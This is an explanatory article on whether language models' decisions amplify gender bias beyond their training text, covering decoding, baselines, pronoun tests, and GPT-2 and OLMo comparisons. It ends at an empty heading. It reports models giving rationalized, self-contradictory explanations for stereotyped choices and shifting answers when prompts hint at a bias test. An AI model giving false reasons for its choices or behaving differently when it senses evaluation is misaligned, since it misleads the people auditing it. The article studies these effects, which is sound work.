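# When language models decide with more bias than the text they learned from

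## Comparing a model's decisions with the text it learned from

A language model is a computer program that predicts text. Given the start of a sentence, it assigns a probability to every word that could come next. It writes by choosing one of those words, adding it to the sentence and repeating the process. A text-only language model is given only text to learn from, with no images or sound. People now use such models to help choose job applicants, suggest diagnoses and assess legal risk, where the model often has to give a single answer.

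Researchers have repeatedly found bias in language models' answers, meaning systematic differences, not justified by the relevant facts, in how a model treats or describes groups. The usual explanation is that models repeat what people wrote. A stronger claim is that a model's choices are more biased than the text it learned from. Testing this claim requires measuring bias in both the text and the choices, but many studies measure only the choices.

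### How a model learns and how it answers

Developers begin with pretraining. They run the model over a very large body of text and adjust its internal numbers so that, at each point, it gives a higher probability to the word that came next. (Models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words, but the difference does not matter here.) This produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably follow instructions.

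Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers may train it to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT), to prefer the better of two answers (direct preference optimization, or DPO), or to produce more answers like those that scored well in a group of its own answers (group relative policy optimization, or GRPO). The training text is everything the model learned from in pretraining and post-training. Post-training can strengthen a weak preference in the base model, so a gap between an assistant's choices and its pretraining text may not have arisen in pretraining.

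In fact pretraining rewards a model for getting proportions right. Suppose that a certain kind of sentence in the pretraining text continues with "she" 60 times in 100 and with "he" 40 times. The standard penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word that came next. If the model gives "she" a probability of q, the average penalty is

−(0.6 × ln q + 0.4 × ln(1 − q)).

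This is lowest at q = 0.6, where it is 0.67. For a model that put 99% on "she", it would be 1.85, because the model would be wrong 40 times in 100, and the penalty for giving the right word a probability of only 1% is large. A well-trained base model should therefore give probabilities near 60 to 40 on this sentence. This is not guaranteed, because real models fit their text only approximately and carry patterns over from one kind of sentence to another.

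The 60 to 40 split comes from co-occurrence, which is how often two words, such as "nurse" and "she", appear near each other. The survey *Gender Bias in Transformer Models* (Nemani, Joel and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of language models that rate "He is a doctor" as more likely than "She is a doctor". A researcher scores an answer of several words by multiplying together the probability of each word given the words before it. Comparing the scores of two answers shows which one the model favours and by how much.

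That preference has different effects in free writing and in decisions. A model writing a story about a nurse can use "they", avoid pronouns, or write about a woman in one run and a man in the next, so the preference shows up as a proportion across many stories. A decision picks one option among several, so a single decision cannot reflect a proportion such as 60%. For example, Hungarian has one pronoun for "he" and "she", so a system translating from Hungarian into English has to pick one. The survey by Nemani and colleagues includes a case in which "He is a nurse. She is a doctor." was translated into Hungarian and came back with the two pronouns swapped, although nothing in the Hungarian favoured either reading.

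### Five things to compare a decision with

Amplification means that a model's outputs lean in the same direction as a baseline, but further. The baseline is whatever the researcher compares the model's decisions with, and five are in common use. For example, a model might have to choose "he" or "she" in 100 sentences about a nurse and 100 about a doctor, where nothing in the sentence indicates which is correct. It might choose "she" for 90 of the nurses and "he" for 70 of the doctors. The figures in this table are invented to show how the comparison works.

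| Baseline | What the researcher measures | Nurses: share female | Doctors: share male |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training text | Pronouns near each job title in the text the model learned from | 80% | 75% |
| Official statistics | Women and men working in each job | 88% | 52% |
| People's beliefs | The share that people guess when asked | 85% | 65% |
| People's decisions | What people choose in the same 100 sentences | 95% | 80% |
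| Equal treatment | No difference between the sexes | 50% | 50% |
| *The model's choices* | | *90%* | *70%* |

The model's 90% for nurses is higher than the figures from its training text, official statistics and people's beliefs, but lower than the figure for people given the same sentences. For doctors, the model leans toward the stereotype 18 points more than official statistics do, but 5 points less than its training text. Two researchers could therefore use the same 100 answers and correctly report opposite results, one that the model amplifies the stereotype about doctors and the other that it softens it, because they compared the answers with different baselines.

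Unlike the other items on the list, equal treatment favors no group, so it contains no bias for a model to amplify. Researchers usually apply it through a paired audit, which compares two cases that are identical except for a sign of group membership, such as a name. The audit can show that a model is biased, which is what matters for many legal and practical purposes, but not that the model is more biased than the text it learned from.

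Garnham, Doehren and Gygax (2015), in *True gender ratios and stereotype rating norms*, compared people's beliefs about occupations with official statistics for English. They took ratings of how people thought 422 occupations divided between men and women, and looked for the real ratios, mostly in British government sources. They found ratios for 290 occupations and judged 205 of those unproblematic. The averages were similar and the correlation was high, with some notable exceptions. Using one baseline in place of the other may therefore make little difference across a long list of jobs, but it can change the conclusion about a single job. A high correlation also doesn't rule out that people exaggerate every ratio by the same factor, since correlation ignores scale. A follow-up article, *What Do True Gender Ratios and Stereotype Norms Really Tell Us?*, adds that beliefs affect how people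 interpret a text whether or not the beliefs are correct. Someone who wants to know whether a model reads sentences as people do should therefore compare it with people rather than with employment figures.

### How 60 to 40 becomes 100 to 0

In the earlier example, the text leans 60 to 40. If the model has learned that proportion exactly and software draws answers at random according to the model's probabilities, the majority option comes up 60% of the time. That matches the text, so there is no amplification.

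Many applications instead use greedy decoding, in which the software always takes the output that the model rates most probable, so the majority option comes up every time. The lean has grown by 40 points although nothing inside the model has changed. The majority option would also come up every time if the text leaned only 51 to 49.

A setting called temperature, written T, covers the range between these two. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. At T = 0.5 the exponent is 2, so 0.6 becomes 0.36 and 0.4 becomes 0.16, and the majority option's share is 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.16), or about 69%. At T = 0.2 it is about 88%, and as T approaches zero the outcome approaches greedy decoding. A temperature above 1 makes the lean weaker than the text's, with T = 2 giving about 55 to 45. A finding that a model amplifies the lean in its training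 text therefore depends partly on the decoding settings, even if the report doesn't mention them.

Greedy decoding is the right policy for accuracy. Suppose a model has to guess the sex of 100 people, 60 of whom belong to the majority, with nothing else to go on. Always guessing the majority gets 60 right. Guessing in proportion gets, on average, 60% of the majority right (36 people) and 40% of the minority (16 people), or 52 in all. More generally, guessing the majority a fraction q of the time is right with probability 0.4 + 0.2q, which is highest when q is 1. *Men Also Like Shopping* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2017) describes the same effect in simple classifiers, which learn to give the majority label every time when they are trained only for accuracy on lopsided data.

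So a sensible rule for guessing is enough to amplify the lean that a model has already learned, without any further prejudice. The accurate policy gets eight more answers right overall, but it loses accuracy only on the minority group, where it gets none of the 40 cases right and proportional guessing got 16.

All 100 cases in the guessing example look alike, but real cases differ in merit, and a small lean then matters only when the merits are close. Suppose a model is choosing between two job candidates, and its odds for the candidate from the favoured group are the odds that the qualifications alone would give, multiplied by 1.5 (the 60 to 40 lean). If the qualifications favour the other candidate by 70 to 30, the combined odds are 1.5 × 30/70, or 0.64. The candidate from the favoured group then has a 39% chance, and greedy decoding still picks the better-qualified one. If the qualifications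 favour the other candidate by only 55 to 45, the combined odds are 1.23 and the decision flips. The lean reverses the decision if the other candidate's advantage is smaller than 60 to 40, but not if it is larger.

How much this matters depends on how many cases are close. Suppose there are 100 pairs of candidates, and merit favours each group equally often. In ten of the pairs, the candidates are close enough for the lean to decide, and merit slightly favours each group in five of those ten. The lean flips five decisions, so the favoured group wins 55 times instead of 50. This is a real injustice to five people, but it is a weaker lean than 60 to 40. In a paired audit, every pair is an exact tie, so the same model with the same decoding picks the favoured group 100 times out of 100. Audits therefore measure a lean where its effect is strongest, and a result of 100 to 0 shows that the lean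 exists and which group it favours, but shows little about how many real applicants it would affect.

### Where the word came from

The term "bias amplification" goes back to a 2017 study of image labelling by Zhao and colleagues. For each activity in a training set, they divided the number of images with a woman by the number with either a woman or a man, and defined this ratio as the activity's bias towards women. They then computed the same ratio from a trained model's labels on new images. For cooking, the ratio was 66% in the training set and 84% in the model's labels. The average amplification across activities was 5 percentage points, and a little under half of the activities showed any. Their baseline was the training data, which they could count because they had all of it. Later papers often use the term with a different baseline.

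### The claim that models are amplifiers

Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji (2026), in *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions*, make the strongest current version of the claim. They call language models "not just mirrors but amplifiers of bias", and write that studies typically find effects exaggerated relative both to the training data and to the humans who produced it. These two comparisons can give different results. As the invented example of the nurses shows, a model can be more biased than its training text without being more biased than the people who wrote it. The paper cites five studies in support, none of which measured the training text.

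*AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) is the most relevant of the five papers, and the only one that both gives models text alone and concerns a social group. It showed twelve versions of five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, short texts in African American English or Standardized American English and compared what the models predicted about the speakers. The baseline was people's beliefs for the models' stereotypes, as recorded in a series of American surveys that began in 1933, and equal treatment of the two dialects for decisions about jobs and criminal sentences. The adjectives that the models attached to speakers of African American English were less favourable than those in any of the surveys.

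This is good evidence of a bias beyond people's recorded beliefs, although the survey respondents were describing African Americans as a named group and the models were responding to a dialect. When the researchers named the group to the models, which matches the surveys more closely, four of the five models gave more favourable adjectives than survey respondents ever had. Because people hold these stereotypes, Hofmann and colleagues infer that the training text contains them. They suggest that models may amplify the harm, but add that "this has never been investigated".

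Two of the other studies compare models with people's decisions. In *Like humans, language models demonstrate face-to-character biases*, Lehr, Lothe and Banaji (2026) showed GPT-4o pairs of computer-generated faces and asked which person was more competent, or more incompetent. The model made the choice predicted by human ratings in 87.83% of 600 trials. The estimated figure for people was 62.65%. Three newer models, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and Claude Sonnet 4.5, made the predicted choice in 89% to 96% of trials. The human figure is an estimate because people in an earlier study had rated the faces one at a time on a nine-point scale, and the researchers converted those ratings into expected choices. They describe the numbers as demonstrations, not precise comparisons. The experiment also used pictures, so it doesn't test text-only use.

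The study leaves open whether the models are more biased than people or only more uniform, which seems like the central question. If 63 people in 100 prefer one face, a model that had learned exactly that split and then reported its top option would choose that face nearly every time. The study's other measure also suggests that the model is more uniform. The facial features that the researchers varied explained 81% of the variance in GPT-4o's nine-point ratings and under 4% of the variance in people's. People disagree a great deal about faces, while repeated runs of one model disagree much less. The result may therefore reflect greedy decoding and not necessarily a stronger prejudice, but it is still not harmless, because an employer who relies on the model gets the uniform answer.

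*Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) has the cleaner human comparison. It compares models' responses to 22 moral dilemmas with those of a representative sample of 285 Americans, but it studies moral choice rather than the treatment of groups.

The fourth study has the weakest connection to group bias. It measures how easily an attitude shifts, and its baseline is the size of effects in earlier human experiments. Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025), in *Kernels of Selfhood*, had GPT-4o write an essay for or against Vladimir Putin and then rate him. In the first experiment, the ratings after the two kinds of essay differed by 3.8 standard deviations, far more than in similar experiments with people. Dividing by the standard deviation also makes the model's effect look larger, because runs of one program probably vary less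 than responses from different people. Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, also dispute the interpretation. They point out that any effect in a language model is mechanically a function of the text it is given, and they see no need to invoke a humanlike self to explain this one.

The last study, *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale* (Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues, 2022), compared pictures from the image generator Stable Diffusion with official American labour statistics. The researchers generated 100 pictures for each of ten occupations. An automated classifier labelled every picture of a flight attendant as female, although women are only a slight majority in the job. For software developers, 99% of the pictures came out as white, against 56% of the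 real workforce. The generator clearly amplified the imbalances in the workforce, but it may have faithfully reproduced those in the captioned pictures it learned from, which could have been far more lopsided.

So the cited evidence gives some support to the claim that models are more biased than people, but it doesn't test whether they are more biased than their training text. The results of comparisons with people are also mixed. In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2023) had 56 models complete sentences with openings such as "We are". Completions from almost all the base models, and from some of those trained to follow instructions, were warmer about the speaker's own group and more hostile to outsiders, but the bias was similar in degree to that of humans.

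Researchers can compare a model with its own training data when the data are public, but the comparison is difficult. *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (2023) makes this comparison for Stable Diffusion, the image generator that Bianchi and colleagues had tested against labour statistics. In the initial comparison, the generator amplified gender bias by 12.57% on average. But the training captions often contained hints about a person's gender, while the test prompts gave little beyond an occupation, so the researchers could not attribute the whole gap to the model. Text raises the same difficulty. A count of "she" near "nurse" includes every sentence about a particular woman who is a nurse, but only a fraction of those sentences resemble a test sentence about an unknown nurse.

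## Choosing whom a pronoun refers to

Researchers can test what a model assumes about an unknown nurse by giving it a sentence with two people and one pronoun, and asking whom the pronoun refers to. In "The doctor phoned the nurse because she was late", either person could have been late. A model that answers "the nurse" has assumed something that isn't in the sentence.

WinoBias, an older public set of 3,160 test sentences, mostly avoids this kind of ambiguity. In "The physician hired the secretary because she was overwhelmed with clients", "she" is the physician, because being overwhelmed is a reason to hire somebody. *Quantifying ChatGPT's gender bias*, published by Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan on AI Snake Oil in 2023, tested two OpenAI models on WinoBias questions. GPT-4 got 26% of the questions wrong when the right answer went against the usual gender split in American jobs, and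 8% when it fitted. GPT-3.5 got 34% and 12% wrong. These are plain mistakes, so they can be counted without deciding what an unbiased answer would look like. But both models had probably seen the WinoBias sentences in training, so their error rates may be different on new sentences.

### Four versions of one sentence

*Gender bias and stereotypes in Large Language Models* (Kotek, Dockum and Sun, 2023) uses new sentences in which a pronoun could refer to either of two people. It is an early example of a forced-choice test with chat-style models. The question ("who was late?") calls for one person, so any bias shows up in which person the model picks.

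A model might pick the nurse for reasons unrelated to gender. It might assume that the person with less power is the one in trouble for being late, or always pick the person named last. To separate these explanations, Kotek and colleagues wrote each sentence in four versions, swapping the two people and the pronoun. This table shows whom a model would pick under each rule.

| Sentence | Person with less power | Person named first | Person named last | Gender stereotype |
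|---|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor phoned the nurse because she was late | nurse | doctor | nurse | nurse |
| The nurse phoned the doctor because she was late | nurse | nurse | doctor | nurse |
| The doctor phoned the nurse because he was late | nurse | doctor | nurse | doctor |
| The nurse phoned the doctor because he was late | nurse | nurse | doctor | doctor |

Only the stereotype gives a different answer when "she" becomes "he" and everything else stays the same.

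The researchers made 60 sentences from 15 such schemas, with pairs such as a pilot and a flight attendant. They gave each sentence to each of four models three times, always in a new session, and collected 720 answers. The models were all released in 2023 and are identified only by number.

### What the models chose

The models were 6.8 times more likely to choose the stereotypically female occupation when the pronoun was "she", and 3.4 times more likely to choose the stereotypically male one when it was "he". Only 5% of their answers mentioned that the sentence was ambiguous. The order of the two people made no significant difference.

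When the researchers added names that indicated each person's gender ("John, the nurse, phoned Mary, the doctor"), the models matched the pronoun to the right person 97% to 99% of the time, even though half of these sentences went against the stereotype. So the models could use clear evidence that a doctor was a woman, and they relied on the stereotype only when the sentence contained no such evidence.

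A model gave the same answer in all three runs 90% of the time. If a model's probabilities for a sentence were 60 to 40 and it answered in proportion, three runs would agree only 28% of the time (0.6³ + 0.4³). Agreement of 90% requires a split of roughly 97 to 3. The answers to each sentence were therefore nearly fixed, but the experiment can't show whether the models' probabilities were that lopsided or whether something close to greedy decoding exaggerated a weaker preference.

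### Beliefs, statistics and a problem with the comparison

Kotek and colleagues compared the models' choices with people's beliefs, taken from published ratings of how male or female each occupation seems, and with official American labour statistics. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is the share of occupation pairs that two lists rank in the same order minus the share that they rank in opposite orders. For "he", the models' choices had a correlation of 0.67 with the ratings and 0.50 with the statistics. For "she", the correlations were 0.49 and 0.46.

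The researchers conclude that the models follow beliefs more closely than facts. The figures for "he" support this, but with only 30 occupations the gap between 0.49 and 0.46 is too small to mean much. These figures are correlations, so they also can't show amplification.

To test for amplification, the researchers plotted how often the models chose each occupation against the share of women or men in it, and against the ratings. With "she", the models chose stereotypically female occupations more often than either baseline predicted and stereotypically male ones less often. The researchers found no parallel effect for "he".

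This comparison has a flaw, because the pronoun can refer to only one of the two people in a sentence. In the invented statistics used earlier, 88% of nurses and 48% of doctors are women. A model's choices can't match both figures, since they add up to 136%. If the nurse and the doctor are equally likely to be late, "she" refers to the nurse with probability 0.88 / (0.88 + 0.48), or 65%, and to the doctor with probability 35%. A model that followed the statistics perfectly would then appear to choose both occupations too rarely for "she". In a pair whose shares add up to less than 100%, it would appear to choose both too often. The flaw can't make a model appear to choose one occupation too often and its partner too rarely, so it probably doesn't explain the whole pattern, but it makes the size of the amplification hard to judge. Even without this flaw, greedy decoding would make a model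 that gives the nurse a 65% probability choose the nurse every time.

### Explanations that contradict each other

After each answer, the researchers asked whether the pronoun could refer to the other person instead. Three of the models said yes in 64%, 82% and 85% of cases, while the fourth said no in 72%. One of the three that usually said yes had first given a single, unqualified answer more than 99% of the time, but when asked, it explained the ambiguity correctly in over 80% of its replies.

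The models often gave wrong reasons for their choices. In one sentence, a teaching assistant reminds a professor about unfinished grading. When the pronoun was "he", a model chose the professor because it was supposedly the closest noun. When only the pronoun was changed, to "she", the model chose the teaching assistant and gave the same reason, though the two nouns can't both be the closest. The models appealed to grammar in this way in about a fifth of all explanations, although grammar doesn't determine whom the pronoun refers to in any of the sentences. Other explanations stated the stereotype outright, for example that the nurse was the only female person mentioned. One reply suggested that "he" might be a fashion model's husband, whom the sentence never mentions.

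Kotek and colleagues call these explanations rationalizations, which seems right. Asking a model why it chose somebody is therefore a poor way to check the choice for bias.

### What the experiment can't establish

The paper concludes that models reflect and even amplify the imbalances in their training data. But the researchers never measured the training text. They chose occupations by people's ratings because they assumed, plausibly, that the text would follow people's beliefs. They also didn't test people on the sentences. Human readers use gender stereotypes to interpret pronouns too, so the models may have been more biased than readers, less biased or about the same.

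The sample is also effectively smaller than 720, because the answers come from only 15 situations. The four versions of each schema share the same occupations and situation, and repeating a question adds little information when the answer is nearly always the same. The direction of the effect is clear, since all four models behaved alike, but figures such as 6.8 are rough.

A more basic objection is that the question may create the bias. Asking "who was late?" implies that there is an answer, so a model with a tiny preference has to reveal it. Levy, Adler and colleagues (2024), in *Gender Bias in Decision-Making with Large Language Models*, put much more pressure on models to choose. They described disagreements between married couples, asked 13 models who was right, and added "You must select 1 or 2." When a model still wouldn't choose, they sometimes reworded the prompt, so the results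 include some verdicts that a model would otherwise have declined to give. Names were the only sign of gender, and every model favoured women relative to a baseline of equal treatment. The scores imply that in disputes between a man and a woman, the models sided with the woman between about 55% and 82% of the time.

Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber (2026), in *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, gave three small models 360 questions about gender as multiple choice, as rating scales and as free text. Stereotyping was strongest and most consistent in multiple choice, even though "unknown" was one of the options. The models gave "unknown" answers more often in free text. Mistral 7B went from the most biased of the three in multiple choice to the least biased in free text. Part of the drop may come from the scoring, because another model sorted the free-text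 answers and counted every refusal or evasion as "unknown".

*To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) reports a contrasting result. Adding a neutral option to a forced choice rarely moved the models' preferences by more than 5 percentage points, and when the models did commit to an answer, they leaned much as they had before. These results are compatible if the option not to choose affects how often a model gives a biased answer much more than it affects which way its answers lean.

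Either way, the objection only slightly weakens the 2023 result. Kotek and colleagues asked an open question with no listed options, so the models could have answered that it was unclear, but they almost never did. Later work by Kotek also found the bias in a task that didn't ask for a choice. In *ProText*, Kotek, Bowler and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrite 640 short texts in a journalistic or humorous style. When a text already used "he" or "she", the models changed the person's gender less than 5% of the time. But when it used "they" or no pronoun, the models frequently added a gender, which tended to be "she" for a nurse and "he" for a doctor. They could easily have left gender out of these rewrites.

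### Whether newer models name the ambiguity

*Correct-Detect* (Shore, Scheinberg and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on this. It used 1,930 sentences, about half of them ambiguous, such as "Ruth told the aunt that she baffled the granddaughter." Both people the pronoun could refer to have the same gender, so the test measures whether a model notices ambiguity and does not test for occupational stereotypes. Without special instructions, GPT-4o recognised 23% of the ambiguous sentences and Llama 3.1 70B recognised 4%.

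Telling GPT-4o that it could answer "Ambiguous" raised its figure on the ambiguous sentences to 83%, but its accuracy on the clear sentences fell from 88% to 42%, because it now called many of those ambiguous too. The same instruction barely changed Llama's answers. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 behaved like GPT-4o, scoring 73% on the ambiguous sentences and 42% on the clear ones. People scored 78% and 77%, although they could also answer "probably", which makes doubt easier to express. The "clear" sentences favour one reading without ruling out the other, so some of the models' "Ambiguous" answers to them are defensible. Still, the instruction seems to have made GPT-4o answer "Ambiguous" more often for both kinds of sentence without making it much better at telling them apart. Shore and colleagues suspect that training rewards confident guesses because "I don't know" earns no credit.

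These models date from 2024 and 2025. None of the newer studies here repeats the doctor-and-nurse test on models from 2026, so it is still unknown whether the latest models would point out the ambiguity without being asked.

There is better evidence that recent models still guess along stereotypical lines. Bolzoni and Capraro (2026), in *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous*, showed ten models childlike phrases such as "My favorit toy is my doll Molly!" and asked for the writer's name, age and gender. GPT-5.5's answers matched the stereotype about 90% of the time and Claude Fable 5's about 88%. Three of the 20 pairs of phrases stated the gender, which raises these figures a little. Qwen3.6 attributed every masculine phrase to a boy but a quarter of the feminine ones to somebody other than a girl, whereas Mistral Small 4 departed from the stereotype more often on the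 masculine phrases. These results don't show amplification, because most children who write about a doll called Molly may well be girls, and the study gives no figure for how many are.

The stereotype may also matter less in running text than in isolated sentences. In *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models*, Kumar, Flint and colleagues (2026) had five open models fill a blank with "he" or "she", as in "The mechanic called to inform the customer that BLANK had completed the repair." When the sentence stood alone, four models' choices correlated with people's beliefs about the role. When the researchers added a sentence before it that used a pronoun for the other person, here the customer, the correlations mostly disappeared, and in most of the models the customer's pronoun became the best predictor of the mechanic's. This is hardly reassuring, because the customer's gender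 is no evidence of the mechanic's, but it does mean that a score from isolated sentences is a poor guide to what a model does in a long document.

A good score on one bias test is weak evidence that a model is unbiased. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) examined 16 reward models, which are programs that score answers during post-training. Six showed no measurable gender preference on Winogender, a pronoun test similar to WinoBias, but three of those preferred stereotypical sentences on another test.

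Models may also respond to signs that they are being tested. In *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* (2025), prompts that hinted at a test of gender bias made models favour "they" more and "he" less. *From Structured Prompts to Open Narratives* (2025) raises the same worry about the doctor-and-nurse sentences, which are now well known. Even if a 2026 model called them ambiguous, a researcher would still need to check whether it is equally careful with an ordinary email about a doctor and a nurse.

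## GPT-2 and OLMo compared with their own training text

Most developers don't publish their training text, so outsiders can't check whether a model is more biased than the text it learned from. They can make the comparison for GPT-2 and OLMo 7B. OpenAI released a sample of web pages from the source it used to train its 2019 model GPT-2. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research organisation, released the entire pretraining corpus of its 2024 model OLMo 7B. The corpus, Dolma, contains about three trillion tokens.

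GPT-2 wrote about jobs with slightly less gender bias than its training text, while OLMo's base model wrote with more bias than its own. Part, perhaps most, of OLMo's excess may come from how the researchers counted.

### Counting gender in a text

Three trillion tokens are too many for a person to read, so researchers count co-occurrences. They find passages that mention a job, such as "nurse", and count the female words ("she", "her", "mother") and male words ("he", "his", "father") in them.

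Bommasani and Liang (2022), in *Trustworthy Social Bias Measurement*, built a general measure of bias on such counts. It converts the counts into shares that add up to 1, then calculates the distance between those shares and the shares in a reference, which must be stated.

Suppose that the passages about a job contain 300 female words and 900 male words, and that the reference is an even split. The shares are 0.25 and 0.75. One common distance is half the sum of the differences:

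½ × (|0.25 − 0.5| + |0.75 − 0.5|) = 0.25.

With two genders and an even reference, the score is the distance of the female share from one half. It runs from 0 to 0.5, and a score of 0.25 means a 75 to 25 split. It doesn't indicate which gender is in the majority.

The counts are crude because they include gendered words that refer to somebody else. "The nurse handed him his coat", for example, adds two male words to the total for nurses. To see how much this matters, Bommasani and Liang had people read Wikipedia passages containing one of eight words, such as "carpenter" or "nurse", and judge which gender each passage associated with the word. The automated count ranked the eight words in nearly the same order as the readers did (a rank correlation of 0.90), but it showed a weaker lean for seven of them. For "nurse", the female share was 87% in the readers' judgements and 60% in the count.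 On average, the female share was 38 percentage points from an even split in the readers' judgements and 27 points in the count. Counting co-occurrences therefore seems to understate how gendered a text is.

### GPT-2

Bommasani and Liang compared three things, including the sample of web pages and a set of 250,000 texts that GPT-2 generated without a prompt. GPT-2 had not been trained on the sampled pages, but they came from the same source as its training text. Each word in the generated texts was drawn at random according to the model's probabilities.

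The third was GPT-2's internal representations, the lists of numbers the model computes for each word in its context. The researchers looked for gender in these numbers with a probe, a simple classifier they trained on human judgements. The probe takes the numbers for "nurse" in a particular passage and predicts whether a reader would associate that nurse with women, men or neither.

They conclude that GPT-2's representations amplified the gender bias in the training text, but that the text it generated was marginally less biased than the training text. They report their results as signed differences, which are easy to misread. A plus seems to mean a shift towards women, not an increase in bias. If it meant more bias, the minus signs for "pilot", "soldier" and "businessman" would mean that the representations were less biased than the training text for all three, which fits the conclusion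 poorly. This table restates the results with a plus read as a shift towards women, in what appear to be percentage points of female share.

| Word | Representations, compared with training text | Generated text, compared with training text |
|---|---|---|
| carpenter | 17.6 towards women | 1.0 towards women |
| dancer | 6.3 towards women | 8.0 towards men |
| librarian | 12.7 towards women | 1.9 towards men |
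| nurse | 1.7 towards women | 11.9 towards men |
| pilot | 6.3 towards men | 0.3 towards women |
| soldier | 4.1 towards men | 4.9 towards women |
| businessman | 2.1 towards men | 4.4 towards women |
| businesswoman | 11.8 towards women | 3.2 towards women |

The representations moved further towards the stereotype for six of the eight words. "Librarian" is hard to classify, because most American librarians are women but most of those in Wikipedia are men who held high posts. "Carpenter" moved against the stereotype, and it moved more than any other word. Without "librarian" and the two words that state a gender, the average shift towards the stereotype across the remaining five jobs is only 0.2 points.

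The comparison also uses a probe to measure bias in the representations but a count to measure it in the text. Bommasani and Liang applied the same two methods to Wikipedia with an older model, BERT. They measured a stronger male lean with the probe than with the count, by 6.5 points for "pilot" and 3.1 for "soldier", which is close to the GPT-2 figures of 6.3 and 4.1. Perhaps both models exaggerate these associations by about the same amount, but probing may just give higher values than counting. The evidence that GPT-2's representations amplify bias is therefore weak.

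The comparison between the two sets of texts is much cleaner, because the researchers counted both in the same way and no prompt influenced what GPT-2 wrote about. The generated text was less stereotyped than the training text for six of the eight words, and by about 5 points on average across the five ordinary jobs. This is roughly what the mathematics of pretraining predicts for a model that samples from its probabilities.

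Bommasani and Liang suggest that biases may lie "dormant" in the representations and emerge when developers train the model further for a particular task. That is possible, but their experiment didn't test it.

### OLMo 7B

Thaler, Köksal and colleagues made a much larger comparison in *How Far Can Bias Go?* (2024, revised in 2026). For each of 220 occupations, they sampled up to 100,000 documents from Dolma that mentioned it. They then counted the male and female words in every sentence that named the occupation.

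They then had three versions of OLMo 7B write about the same 220 occupations: the base model, a version trained with SFT, and Instruct, which was trained with SFT and then DPO. They gave each version 23 prompts per occupation, 13 neutral, five flattering and five unflattering. They generated 50 texts for each combination of occupation, prompt and decoding setting. With four decoding settings, that made about a million texts per model (220 × 23 × 4 × 50), or over three million in all. The researchers classed a text as female if it contained female words and no male ones, and as male if it contained male words and no female ones. They discarded texts with both or neither.

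Dolma leans heavily towards men. Only 28 of the 220 occupations appear more often with female words than with male ones, and the most female is "homemaker", at 85%. Dolma also underrepresents women in most of the occupations compared with official American labour statistics. A model that matched Dolma exactly would therefore still make many jobs look more male than they are in those statistics.

| | Average distance from an even split | Average change in women's share, compared with Dolma |
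|---|---|---|
| Dolma | 0.25 | |
| Base model | 0.35 | −8.5 points |
| SFT model | 0.21 | +10.5 points |
| Instruct model | 0.25 | +27.1 points |

The average lean was 75 to 25 in Dolma and 85 to 15 in the base model's texts. Taken at face value, this means the base model amplified the lean in its pretraining text.

However, the main change in the base model seems to be a general shift towards men, rather than a push further in the direction each job already leaned. The researchers grouped the occupations into 22 sectors, and women's share fell in 21 of them. In personal care, which includes hairdressers and nannies and is among the few sectors that Dolma associates more with women, their share fell from about 58% to about 52%, so the lean shrank. The average lean still increased because most of the jobs leaned towards men to begin with.

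(The sector scores are a poor guide to individual jobs. Cleaning scores only 0.02 in Dolma, but it contains just four occupations, and "homemaker" alone is 0.35 away from an even split. The average for the four can't be below 0.09, so the researchers probably pooled the jobs in each sector, which lets opposite leans cancel out. This would also explain why the overall average of 0.25 is higher than the average of the sector scores, which is 0.20.)

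Decoding might also have contributed. Two of the four settings limited the model to its more probable words, and one lowered the temperature to 0.7. Thaler and colleagues conclude that the settings made little practical difference, because the decoding settings and the type of prompt explained less than 3% of the variation in women's share. But a setting can lower women's share noticeably and still explain little of the variation. If the choice of gender were a single draw, a temperature of 0.7 would turn a female share of 25% into 17%. If women's share varied from case to case with a standard deviation of 30 points, that drop of 8 points in one of the four settings would explain only about 1% of the variation. Averaged over all four settings, the drop would be 2 points, so the low temperature could account for some of the base model's 8.5 points but probably not most of them.

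### One score for two opposite leans

Dolma and the Instruct model have the same average score, 0.25, but they lean in opposite directions. The score measures the size of a lean, not whether it is towards men or women. In business and finance, for example, Dolma scores 0.26 and the Instruct model 0.23, even though women's share rose from about 24% to about 70%. The scores alone therefore don't show how much changed after post-training.

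The paper's use of the word "amplification" is also confusing. Thaler and colleagues subtract women's share in Dolma from women's share in the model's texts, and call a positive result amplification and a negative one de-amplification. By this formula the base model de-amplifies, even though the paper also concludes, correctly on its own figures, that the base model amplifies gender bias. The Instruct model, which moved against the lean of its pretraining text, gets the largest amplification score.

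If amplification means a larger lean in the same direction, the base model amplifies Dolma's lean towards men, the SFT model mostly weakens it, and the Instruct model reverses it in most occupations. The Instruct model still leans towards men in construction, where women's share rose by only 10 points and stayed far below half.

The reversal is surprising because the post-training text leans towards men too. In the example answers used for SFT, 61% of the gendered words near occupations were male. Men were also in the majority in the pairs of answers used for DPO, but the imbalance was smaller in the preferred answers (12.8%) than in the rejected ones (20.4%). Thaler and colleagues suggest that this difference pushed the Instruct model towards women. This is plausible because DPO trains a model to move away from the rejected answers and towards the preferred ones, and can push it past the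 preferred answers' own balance. But they didn't test the explanation by changing the pairs and retraining the model.

*Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026) found a similar pattern in OLMo 3, a newer model in the same family. The researchers had successive versions of the model write stories about invented people, specifying each person's occupation and education but not their gender. Each stage of post-training made the model more likely to make the person a woman. By the end, women's share of the characters exceeded their share in official American statistics, except in heavily male jobs. Female words outnumbered male ones by only 7.7% in the SFT text, which the researchers consider too little to explain the effect.

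### Preferences in sentences without gendered words

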